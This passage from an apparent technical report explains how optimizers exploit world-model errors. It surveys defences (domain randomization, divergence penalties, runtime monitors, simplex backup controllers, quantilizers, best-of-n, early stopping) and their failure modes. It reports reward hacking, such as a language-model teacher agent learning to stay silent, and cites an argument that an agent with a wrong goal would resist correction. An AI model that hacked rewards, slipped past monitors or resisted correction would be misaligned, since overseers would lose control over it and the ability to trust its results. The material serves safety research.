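Randomization can only vary what the engineer has made adjustable. On the care home's map, the back corridor takes 7 minutes from the junction and the main corridor takes 8. The 7 minutes include 3 for the fire door leg, which really takes 6. Suppose the planner multiplies the time of each leg by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. The fire door leg then takes between 2.4 and 3.6 minutes, so no version of the map comes close to the real 6. The back corridor still looks faster on average, and also in the worst case, where it takes 8.4 minutes and the main corridor takes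 9.6.

Factors between 1 and 2 would include the real building, but the planner would still choose the back corridor, which would take 10.5 minutes on average and at most 14. The main corridor would take 12 minutes on average and at most 16. The wider range makes the worst-case figure safe to rely on, since the real trip takes 10 minutes, but it doesn't correct the choice of route because it gives the fire door no more uncertainty than any other leg.

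Errors in the simulator's code are harder to cover, because every randomized copy runs the same code. For example, the distance error in PhysX that threw cans out of baskets does not depend on the can's weight or the basket's friction, so a policy could be rewarded for the same false contact however much randomization changes those values.

### Several physics engines

Training in several engines can expose errors of this kind if the engines don't share them. In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to imitate 14 human motions in up to three simulators at once: IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis. They then tested the policies in a fourth, MuJoCo, without further training.

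| Simulators used in training | Success rate in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| IsaacSim | 4% |
| Genesis | 12% |
| IsaacGym | 50% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 10% |
| All three | 56% |

Policies trained in IsaacSim and Genesis had these low rates even though they succeeded 96 and 100 percent of the time in their own simulators. A high score in one simulator was therefore almost no evidence of success in another. Training in all three simulators worked much better than training in IsaacSim or Genesis alone, but only slightly better than training in IsaacGym alone. Adding a simulator doesn't always help, since policies trained in both IsaacSim and Genesis did worse in MuJoCo than policies trained in Genesis alone. The policies also need to train in all the simulators during the same period. When Lei and colleagues used the simulators one after another, policies partly forgot what they had learned in the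 earlier ones.

On one motion, they also compared training in several engines with ordinary domain randomization. Policies trained in a single randomized simulator succeeded in MuJoCo 10 percent of the time, as did a policy trained in two simulators without randomization. A policy trained in all three simulators succeeded every time. This is limited evidence that engines differ in ways that randomizing friction and mass does not reproduce.

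Lei and colleagues also ran their policies successfully on a real humanoid robot, but they report no real-world success rates and no real-robot comparison with single-simulator training. They therefore measured the benefit only in transfer to another simulator, MuJoCo. MuJoCo is a substitute for reality and may share simplifications with the three training simulators, such as treating the robot's parts as perfectly rigid. Two of those three, IsaacGym and IsaacSim, use PhysX, so an error in PhysX could affect both.

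The paper gives a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller gap to reality than any single one. The proof assumes that some mixture is closer to the real world than each individual simulator and that the developer has found the right proportions. If one engine is nearly correct and the others are poor, mixing in the poor ones makes the model worse. The proof is also about a simulator that can switch engines at every step, but in training each simulated robot stays in one engine.

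### Average and worst-case performance

Most of these methods reward a policy's average performance, which an exploit can raise even if it works in only some of the models. Suppose a plan that exploits no model errors scores 5 in each of five models, and another plan exploits an error in one model to score 30 there but scores zero in the rest. The second plan averages 6, so the planner chooses it. A planner that compared the plans' lowest scores would choose the first.

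A vote limits the effect of a single very high score, because it counts the models in which the policy improves and ignores the size of the gain. But ME-TRPO's 70 percent threshold accepts a policy change that helps in four models out of five and is disastrous in the fifth. Anyone certifying safety would want to know about the fifth model, because it may be the only accurate one.

Planning for the lowest score has drawbacks. A single badly wrong model can cause every good plan to be rejected, and the policy becomes more cautious as the set of models grows. Afrin and Shihab also found no clear advantage to using the lowest score in a small experiment with real models. Five automatic judges scored up to 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and choosing by the lowest score found correct answers about as often as choosing by the average. Using five judges instead of one improved the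 choice a little and reduced how much the chosen answer was overrated. By their measure, panels of four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, so taking the lowest score could remove little independent error.

A policy's worst result over sampled models is also weak evidence about models that the sample missed. If the policy fails in 1 percent of the randomized simulators, 100 random draws have a 37 percent chance of including none of those. The chance is higher if the optimizer trained on the same 100 draws, because it has selected a policy that does well in them. Testing the finished policy on fresh draws from the same ranges corrects for this selection, but it cannot detect an error that every draw contains.

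## Keeping the optimizer inside the model's validated domain

An error that every model shares matters only if the optimizer reaches it. Developers can therefore confine the search to the validated domain, the states and actions on which they have checked the model against reality. The care home staff could do this by limiting the planner to corridors the robot has often travelled.

### Support and the density ratio

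The *support* of a dataset is the set of state-action pairs that occur in it. A support constraint forbids the policy from visiting any other pair. If there are finitely many pairs, this constraint keeps C, the largest density ratio, finite.

The ratio C can still be large. The fire door is in the support of the care home's log, yet using it on every trip gave a ratio of 200. The staff could instead allow only legs that account for at least 1 in 20 logged steps. A policy can spend at most all of its steps on one leg, so C would then be at most 20. This rule excludes the fire door, but it also excludes any good route that the robot has seldom used.

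A simpler rule restricts only the actions, allowing the policy to choose any action that the data contain for the current state. But small differences between the old and new policies multiply over a run. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions at random, and the new one always takes the first. The new policy is only twice as likely to take that action at each step, yet after ten steps it is certain to be in a state that the old policy may have reached only once in 1,024 runs.

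### Trust regions and divergence penalties

A trust region limits how far each update can move the policy. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses a bound much like the second simulation lemma to show why this helps. The bound depends on m, the model's average error on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, and p, the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, both measured as total variation distance. An update that raises the predicted return by more than the bound also raises the true return. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and m = p = 0.01, the bound is 5.8 and the maximum return is 10, so few real updates would raise the predicted return by enough.

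A policy can also drift far over many updates that each stay within the limit. If each update can add one percentage point to the chance of taking the back corridor, 45 updates can raise it from 50 to 95 percent. The bound covers the final policy only if the developers have collected new data along the way.

A penalty on divergence from a fixed reference policy prevents this drift. The optimizer maximizes

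predicted return − λ × divergence from the reference policy,

where the reference is usually the policy that collected the data or an imitation of it. The choice of divergence matters a great deal for rare acts. The χ² divergence is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus 1, so it can never exceed C − 1. The table shows how likely a disastrous act can become under a limit of 0.01 on each measure, taken over a whole run.

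| Measure limited to 0.01 | Act that the reference policy takes once in a million runs | Act that it never takes |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence | 0.16% | 0 |
| χ² divergence | 0.01% | 0 |

Even the strictest of these limits lets the act become about a hundred times as common, so a system that runs a million times a day would do it about 100 times a day instead of once. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that limiting total variation from the reference policy is a poor safeguard even when that policy is perfectly trustworthy. Under such a limit, only the actions the optimizer scores highest become more likely, and these are the actions to worry about if the score is wrong.

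### Action probabilities and visited states

A developer can apply these limits to the policy's choices in each state or to the states it ends up visiting. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compare the two. Their subject is wrong rewards, but the central step of their proof also works for a wrong world model. If s is the standard deviation of the model's error across the test data, then

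error under the policy ≤ test error + s √χ²,

where χ² compares the state-action pairs that the policy visits with those in the data. On the care home's log, the test error is 0.003 minutes per step and s is about 0.095. Sending one step in five through the fire door makes χ² about 40, and the bound allows an error of 0.6 minutes per step, which is the actual error. Limiting χ² to 0.08 would allow at most one step in 100 through the door and cap the error at 0.03.

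For rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward has a correlation of r with the true one on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Measuring gains over that policy in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, any proxy gain above 0.44 guarantees a true gain.

They also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can give such a guarantee. In their counterexample, one action leads permanently from a good state to a bad one. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the reference policy takes this action 1 percent of the time, while the new policy takes it 2 percent of the time. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the good state is only about 0.004, but the good state's share of the discounted time spent in these two states falls from about half to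 about a third.

The same thing happened in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. When a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step, its actions stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward for three of the paper's tasks. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tasks.

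| Training | Glucose control | Pandemic response | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.3 | −2.3 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.6 | −57.4 |
| χ² penalty on action probabilities | −74.8 | −12.3 | −1.3 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 | −11.2 | −1.2 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.7 | −0.9 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the penalty on visited states and actions improved on the reference policy in the glucose control and pandemic tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, so a developer who cannot see the true reward would probably get somewhat worse results.

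Limits on visited states can also fail when the world model is wrong, because the planner can only calculate which states the policy would visit according to the model. If the model mispredicts where an action leads, the policy can stay inside the validated domain in simulation but leave it in reality. Limits on action probabilities avoid this problem because checking them doesn't require predicting where the policy will go.

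### Short simulated runs

Another approach limits how many steps the optimizer simulates at a time. Janner and colleagues' method, MBPO, starts each simulated run from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and stops after k steps. The agent learns from many short runs instead of a few long ones, so predictions stay close to real data.

Their first bound for this method was tightest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. One simulated step reduces the loss from relying on the old policy's data in proportion to the policy change p, but adds a loss in proportion to the model's error under the new policy. The bound assumed that this error could be as large as m + 2p, which always exceeds p. When Janner and colleagues measured the error, it grew more slowly than that as the policy changed, especially in models trained on more data. If the measured error is below p, the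 revised bound is tightest at some k above 0. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.1 and an error of 0.09, the best k is about 11.

On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method after 3 million. On a hopping robot, one-step runs kept much of the benefit, 200-step runs did worse than shorter ones, and 500-step runs were too inaccurate to learn from. Predicted and real returns were highly correlated on the hopping task, and the model tended to underestimate real returns across all the tasks. Both findings are good evidence against exploitation in these experiments, but they can't be attributed to short runs alone, because MBPO also used an ensemble and kept collecting real data.

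A fixed run length is too long where the model is poor and too short where it is good. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead ends each run before it leaves the region where the model is certain, and gives a lower bound on the true return for such runs. Small errors can still build up inside that region. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Infoprop, a method that keeps a running total of the uncertainty.

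Infoprop separates the randomness that an ensemble attributes to the world from the disagreement among its networks. For each simulated next state, it calculates how uncertain the corresponding real state would be. If chance has a variance of 4 and disagreement a variance of 1, the remaining variance is 4 × 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the networks agree exactly, it is zero. Infoprop converts this uncertainty into a measure of lost information and stops the run in either of two cases:

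- A single step loses more information than 99 percent of predictions on the recorded data.
- The total loss exceeds 100 times the loss of a very precise prediction, one at the 1st percentile.

On the hopping robot, this allowed runs of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution, whereas MBPO's 11-step runs spread widely. The agent learned at least as well as earlier methods on several tasks but was unstable on a simulated humanoid. The method assumes that the ensemble has no bias inside the trusted region, so an error that every network shares does not stop a run.

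Replanning while acting limits how much an agent relies on the model. The planner that Spieler and Behnke tested looks three steps ahead but takes only the first action before replanning. But replanning cannot undo actions the agent has already taken. In the care home, the robot discovers the slow door after spending 2 minutes in the back corridor. Going on takes 8 more minutes and turning back takes 10, so even a perfect new plan goes through the door.

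### Operating domains, monitors and backup controllers

Once a system is in use, the developers can declare an operating domain, a list of the conditions they have validated it under. For the robot, this might be the ground floor, in daytime, with a dry floor and a load under 10 kilograms. Makers of self-driving cars call theirs an operational design domain. Such a list can include only conditions that somebody thought of and that the system can detect. If nobody lists a dry floor as a condition, the robot will keep driving when the floor is wet.

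A runtime monitor can catch some of these omissions by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. A defense of Guaranteed Safe AI by some of its proponents, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes monitors as a second layer of protection for when the world model is wrong. Its example is a table tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, without any certified limit on the error. A monitor could detect when real shots differ from what this approximation predicts and switch to a backup controller.

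A monitor needs time to tell a wrong model from bad luck. In the model of the robot's grid, a move east has a 0.6 chance of success, but on a wet floor the true chance is 0.3. Even a monitor designed to distinguish exactly these two values needs about 25 attempts, on average, before the evidence favors the lower one by 100 to 1. That delay is acceptable when the only harm is late deliveries.

Monitoring does not protect against rare and irreversible harm. Suppose the model puts the chance of a dangerous spill at one in a million per delivery when it is really one in 1,000. At the true rate, 500 deliveries would pass without a spill 61 percent of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence, and the first strong evidence of the error is likely to be a spill.

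Recent tests suggest that learned world models can supply a useful warning signal. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues measured surprise as the KL divergence between a model's prediction of its next internal state and its estimate after seeing the new observation. In driving and navigation simulators, surprise rose as they added more noise to the sensors. Their agent ignored the sensors that caused the most surprise and generally kept more of its performance than agents without this mechanism. At least one sensor always worked in these tests.

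For an agent with only one sensor, Zollicoffer and colleagues use a related measure, the model's error in reconstructing an image, to reject bad observations and rely on the model's prediction instead. This is sensible when the camera is faulty, but it is dangerous when the model is wrong, for example when it predicts an open corridor and the camera correctly shows a closed fire door. Either fault can produce a high surprise score, so a safety monitor should stop the agent or hand over control rather than rely more on the model.

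In the simplex design, an advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simple baseline controller can bring it back to safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version in which the verifier checks, at each step, whether the baseline controller could still recover after the next two steps. If it couldn't, the baseline takes over at once. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller is always safe.

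Suppose the robot moves at 1 meter per second toward a staircase and can stop within 1 meter. With two checks per second, two more steps would carry it another meter, so the baseline controller takes over with 1.5 to 2 meters left. Engineers then need a proof about braking, which they can test thoroughly, instead of one about a long and complicated plan.

The proof still depends on a world model, though a much smaller one. If a wet floor doubles the stopping distance to 2 meters, the robot falls down the stairs. The advanced controller also chooses the states from which the baseline must recover, so if it is an optimizer, it may favor a shortcut past the stairs where the model overestimates the robot's braking. The design also requires a safe fallback, which a delivery robot has but an agent that has already sent an email does not.

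Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a learned version of this idea, a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the nearest one that avoids both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. The filter reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the average number of failures, but it has no rigorous guarantees.

### Events with no precedent

Divergence penalties also depend on the reference policy. Developers rarely have a formula for how trusted people act, so they train a model to imitate those people and penalize divergence from that model. Cohen and colleagues show that a new policy can match the imitator exactly and still have infinite KL divergence from the people's policy if the imitator gives a small probability to an action the people never take.

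Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable rule that the people might be following and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any rule that fits the record, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then does whatever gets a high score. The imitator cannot rule out the second rule because both fit the record equally well. If describing the event, the score and the switch takes Δ extra bits of program, rules of this kind keep at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's probability. An optimizer can therefore wait for the event and then pursue a nearly maximal score while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator to at most Δ bits. For Δ = 20, this limit is about 14 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

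Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events because it cannot rule out that the world will turn bad after one. Here, the same kind of doubt gives the optimizer more freedom. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite the enormous datasets collected for them.

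They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, with a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. It learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the reference model also predicted more silence. An automatic judge rated the original model's conversations better than those of the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time.

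The harm from this reward hacking was mild, but the theorem applies equally to a high score that comes from an error in a world model. A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn something the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations into something that happens every time. A limit of 0.01 nats per step adds up to the same budget over 1,000 steps, so a tight limit on each step can still permit a drastic change over a run. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, silence did not become less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more frequent.

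Cohen and colleagues propose using a pessimistic imitator as the reference, which considers several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the imitator uses 0.7 and 0.2 and asks for help the remaining 10 percent of the time. As long as the true model is in the set, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all plausible explanations of the data.

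## Limiting how hard the optimizer searches

Developers can limit how hard the optimizer searches even if they lack the uncertainty estimates needed for pessimism and the tests needed to establish a validated domain. In the thousand-plan example, a plan picked at random has a 1 percent chance of being badly predicted, while the highest-scoring plan has a 99 percent chance. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the search. A weaker search gives a chance between the two, and developers can use one without knowing which ten plans the model gets wrong.

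### Picking at random from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The designer chooses a fraction q and a base distribution, which is a trusted source of plans. For the care home, the base distribution could be the routes that staff take, weighted by how often they take them. The quantilizer ranks the plans by predicted score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the staff. As q shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer that considers only routes the staff sometimes take.

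The main result limits the harm this can do. Let D(a) be the probability that the base distribution picks plan a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D. Drawing only from them divides their probabilities by q and gives every other plan a probability of zero. A plan on the boundary gets somewhat less than its full share. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan, and

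expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a).

A quantilizer caps the density ratio C at 1/q, which the designer sets. With q = 0.1, it therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution. The proof doesn't depend on which plans are harmful, why the model overrates them or how many plans there are.

In the thousand-plan example, the base distribution is uniform over all 1,000 plans, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans. On average, about 4.5 of those are badly predicted, so the chance of picking one is 4.5 percent, below the bound of 10 percent. The chosen plan's score averages 2.1, compared with 15.4 for the maximizer. With a million plans in the same proportions, the quantilizer's figures stay the same, while the maximizer's get worse.

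Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher average score under the same limit on harm. If a method picks some plan a with probability Q(a) greater than D(a)/q, and all the harm comes from that plan, the method's expected harm exceeds 1/q times the base distribution's. To stay within the limit wherever the harm lies, a method must therefore keep Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan. It then gets the highest average score by giving the top-scoring plans as much probability as this allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

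Some methods that look similar to quantilization don't limit the possible harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers algorithms that add a bonus to the predicted score for imitating people and then take the single best action. If actions vary continuously, like a steering angle, every exact action has a base probability of zero, so the possible harm has no limit. A quantilizer avoids this by choosing its action at random.

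### What fraction to use

A weaker search also misses good plans. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average true value of 2.29, compared with 1.24 for a random plan from the top-scoring tenth.

To choose q, a designer needs an estimate of k, the average amount by which the model overrates plans from the base distribution. Underrated plans count as zero in this average. Treating overrating as the harm in Taylor's bound gives

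average true value ≥ average score of the top fraction − k/q.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and k is 0.01. For example, the model could be right about 999 plans in 1,000 and overrate the other one by 10.

| Fraction q | Average predicted score | Largest possible overrating, k/q | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
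| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best at a q of about 0.03, but only if the assumed k is right. If k is really 0.1, the guarantee at that q falls to −1.07, which is worse than copying the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that as a designer keeps lowering q, performance will seem to improve while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies quantilizing agents that may observe the wrong reward, leaves open how such an agent could adjust its own threshold from experience.

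A small net error is not enough for a quantilizer's guarantee to hold. If the model leaves out large effects of ordinary plans, half of them good and half bad, the errors cancel across the base distribution, but the top-scoring plans might have mostly bad omitted effects. Carey proves that if the omitted effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If the omitted losses are limited but the gains are not, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

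Carey's experiments give mixed support for quantilizers. The experiments used three simulated tasks with wrong objectives, so they tested protection against reward hacking, not model exploitation. In one task, a hopping robot earned its reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary learning algorithm made it lean until it fell over. Carey trained approximate quantilizers by imitating only the human demonstrations with the highest rewards. The quantilizers did better than the optimizer on the true objective in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. According to Carey, Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at the same method in 2017 for planning in a learned world model, though without much analysis of why it works.

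### The best of n samples

Developers of language models often use a simpler limit. They sample n outputs from the base model and keep the one that scores highest, a method that Gui and colleagues studied. The harm from that output can't exceed the total harm from all n, so its expected harm is at most n times that of a single output from the base model. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound.

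The method's KL divergence from the base distribution has an exact formula. Let u be an output's quantile, meaning the share of base outputs that score no higher. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a quantile below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹, and

KL = ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is 1.40 for 10 draws, 5.91 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. Ties between outputs can only lower it.

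Best-of-n sampling is safe because it makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution (the relative density, nuⁿ⁻¹, is never more than n), not because its KL divergence is small. If the base distribution produces an act once in a million draws, the best of 10 draws will be that act at most once in 100,000 times. Another policy with the same KL divergence, 1.40, could produce it 13 percent of the time. A developer who knows only the KL divergence therefore has a much weaker guarantee than one who knows how the optimizer chose its output.

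In the thousand-plan example, drawing a few plans and keeping the best works about as well as quantilizing.

| Limit on the search | Badly predicted plan chosen, quantilizer | Badly predicted plan chosen, best of n | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1/2, n = 2 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| q = 1/10, n = 10 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 10% |
| q = 1/100, n = 100 | 40% | 33% | 100% |

Both methods require many draws when the limit is loose, since finding a plan in the top millionth takes about a million draws. *BOND* (2024) describes a way to train a language model to produce what best-of-n selection would have chosen, without drawing n outputs each time. It estimates an output's quantile by drawing more outputs and counting how many score no higher. But training introduces its own errors, and the bound applies to the exact selection rule, not to a network that imitates it. According to a comment in the newsletter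 of Forethought, a research organization, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Accepting the first plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that scores above a set threshold. If it draws plans at random from the base distribution and takes the first that passes, it is a quantilizer with q equal to the share of plans above the threshold, so it has the same bound. But a satisficer can also generate plans by strong optimization and stop at the first that passes, in which case it may return the same exploit as a maximizer.

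The threshold also has to be low enough for accurately predicted plans to reach. If almost none can reach it, nearly every plan the designer accepts will be badly predicted. In the thousand-plan example, 16 percent of the plans that score above 2 are badly predicted, compared with 74 percent of those above 3 and more than 99.9 percent of those above 5.

Even with a modest threshold, accepted plans are worse on average than their scores. Suppose each score is the true value plus an error that averages zero. A plan of a given value is more likely to pass when its error is positive, so the errors of accepted plans average more than zero. This effect is called the satisficer's curse, after a 2013 economics working paper, *The Satisficer's Curse*.

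The effect can be large. If true values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, plans that score at least 2 are worth 1.32 on average, and about 82 percent of them are worth less than 2. To accept plans worth 2 on average, the designer has to raise the threshold to about 3.5, which cuts the share of plans that pass from 8 percent to 0.6 percent. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this bias doesn't grow with the number of plans available.

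### Specifications that can be fully satisfied

Dalrymple and colleagues use a related idea when they require that an AI system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely. They allow a reward function as a specification only if the reward has an upper limit. Once the care home's verifier has proved that a route takes less than 20 minutes, the search can stop before it finds more errors in the map.

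How much it helps to stop at the first plan that passes depends on how many plans pass. If half of the routes that staff use take less than 20 minutes on the map, a search that samples those routes at random and stops at the first one under 20 minutes at most doubles the expected harm, compared with picking any of the routes at random. If only one ordinary plan in a million meets the specification, finding one takes as much selection as picking the best of about a million plans. Specifications for difficult tasks are probably this hard to meet. A search that doesn't sample from a trusted distribution has no such bound on harm, even if the specification is easy to meet.

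Pressure to exploit model errors also remains if the system maximizes something else subject to the specification. Suppose the care home asks for as many deliveries as possible while keeping the predicted risk of a collision below 1 in 10,000 per trip. The optimizer will speed the robots up until the predicted risk reaches that limit. This favors routes where the model underestimates the risk, because they seem to allow higher speeds. The specification relieves the pressure only if the search for more deliveries also stops at some point.

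Dalrymple and colleagues warn that, because of Goodhart's law, a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable when a system is very good at optimizing or planning, and they do not claim that a specification with an upper limit is enough by itself. The verifier's world model may also have to be highly accurate, for the same reason.

### Stopping before the turning point

Learning algorithms improve a policy through many small updates, so developers can also limit the search by ending training early. Stopping early is hard to time, but it helps when true return rises at first and falls later, as it did for the planner without a safeguard in Kidambi and colleagues' experiments.

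*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a rule for when to stop training on a proxy reward that differs from the true one. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Its return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards, so every reward function has a direction in which return rises fastest. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. An update less than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction is then less than 90° from the true one, so it must raise the true return. As training continues, the limits on what a policy can do turn the updates further from the proxy's direction. The rule is to stop training when the angle reaches 90° − θ, which is 60° if θ is 30°.

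This rule kept true return from declining in all the paper's experiments. But it often stopped too soon, and the average loss of reward was between 10 and 44 percent, depending on the size and type of environment. It also requires the developer to know θ, which measures how wrong the reward could be. The rule doesn't carry over directly to a wrong world model, because errors in the transition probabilities change the frequencies as well as the return.

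Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate in advance the point where further optimization starts to do harm. In their account, a trained system never fully achieves its training objective, because its network has limited capacity, its training data or simulated environment only approximates the world, and its training stops short of the optimum. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Whether strong optimization helps or harms depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal. Nobody can calculate that tail, because nobody can write the true goal down as a formula.

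Maier and colleagues add that a mistake may be irreversible, because a capable agent with a wrong goal has reasons to resist correction, which would lower its score. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, and propose either stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity.

The argument is strongest as a reason not to assume that more optimization is safe. Its claim that harmful optimization is a plausible default is less certain, because Gui and colleagues found that declines were uncommon in their tests of reward models. The proposal also doesn't specify how large the limit should be, and people can't tell whether a given margin is wide enough if they can't locate the turning point. A quantilizer at least replaces the unknown turning point with k, which people can estimate by observing how ordinary plans turn out.

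For world models, the turning point is also easier to look for than Maier and colleagues' argument suggests, because their true goal depends on human preferences, while the robot's actual travel time can be measured. The staff can strengthen the search a little at a time, try each new policy in the building and stop when real performance falls. This method is reasonable where failures do little harm, but poor where one failure is a disaster. The change can also be abrupt. In the thousand-plan example, tightening q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the chance of a badly predicted plan from 4.5 to 40 percent.

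### Many decisions in a row

A bound on one decision can be too weak for a system that makes thousands of them. Suppose the way staff make deliveries causes a serious accident once in 100,000 trips. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one in every 1,000 trips, which at 50 deliveries a day is one every 20 days. Establishing with 95 percent confidence that the staff's accident rate is that low would take about 300,000 trips without an accident.

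Quantilizers are less effective at limiting harm that depends on a combination of decisions. Suppose ten robots each choose one of ten places to park overnight. One robot parked outside the fire exit is harmless, but ten would block it. If the base distribution picks places uniformly at random, all ten robots park there on average once in 10 billion nights. If that place has the highest score, ten separate quantilizers with q = 0.1 will all choose it every night. Each quantilizer can make a choice at most 10 times as likely as the base distribution does, but ten of them together can make a combination of choices 10 billion times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

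The designer can instead quantilize all ten decisions together, drawing complete parking arrangements from the base distribution and picking one from the top tenth. The exit is then blocked at most once in a billion nights, but this gives up most of the benefit of search. For 100 independent decisions with normal scores of standard deviation 1, choosing each one from its top tenth raises the average score per decision by 1.75, while choosing the whole sequence from the top tenth raises it by only 0.18.

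If harms add up from one state to the next, a middle course is to limit how much more often the new policy visits each state than the base policy does. The same limit then applies to the total harm. Standard methods can efficiently compute the best policy within this limit. The parking example shows why the assumption is dangerous, because the harm in that case comes entirely from the combination.

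### Useful plans that ordinary behavior never produces

The inequality Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q also limits how often a quantilizer chooses good plans. Suppose the staff would come up with an excellent new delivery system once in a million attempts. For a quantilizer to choose it half the time, q can be at most 0.000002, so the limit on expected harm is at least 500,000 times the expected harm under the base distribution. If the plan never occurs in the base distribution, the quantilizer can't choose it at any value of q.

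Carey, in the post *when to use quantilization*, recommends the method for tasks where a modest improvement is enough. It works best when some fairly common actions are much better than the average one. If no such actions exist, imitation is the better choice. People must also express everything important either in the score or through their own behavior. Carey leaves open whether any pivotal real task meets these conditions. MIRI mentions another option, limiting the system's impact in only some domains to keep more of the benefit where strong optimization is acceptable.

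The base distribution must also be trustworthy, and *Embedded Agency* asks where such a distribution could come from. A network trained to imitate people may give some probability to acts that no person would do, as Cohen and colleagues showed for limits based on KL divergence. A small q can then make those acts common.

### Limited optimizers that build unlimited ones

A satisficer accepts any plan that passes its threshold, and "build a powerful maximizer and let it do the job" may pass easily. The maximizer would have no limit on its search, even though the satisficer did.

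Taylor replies that maximizing can be an effective way to satisfice without being an effective way to quantilize. If one in a billion plans from the base distribution hands the task to a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan at most once in 10 million times. This works when such plans are very rare in the base distribution. It is much less reassuring if the distribution describes what software engineers do, because they run optimizers every day. If one ordinary plan in 100 involves a strong search program, the same quantilizer could choose such a plan every time without breaking its bound.

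*Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its selection rule when it improves itself or designs a successor. A designer who wants the limit to last must therefore check each new system for it, or stop the quantilizer from building optimizers at all.

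## Searching for a model's errors before relying on it

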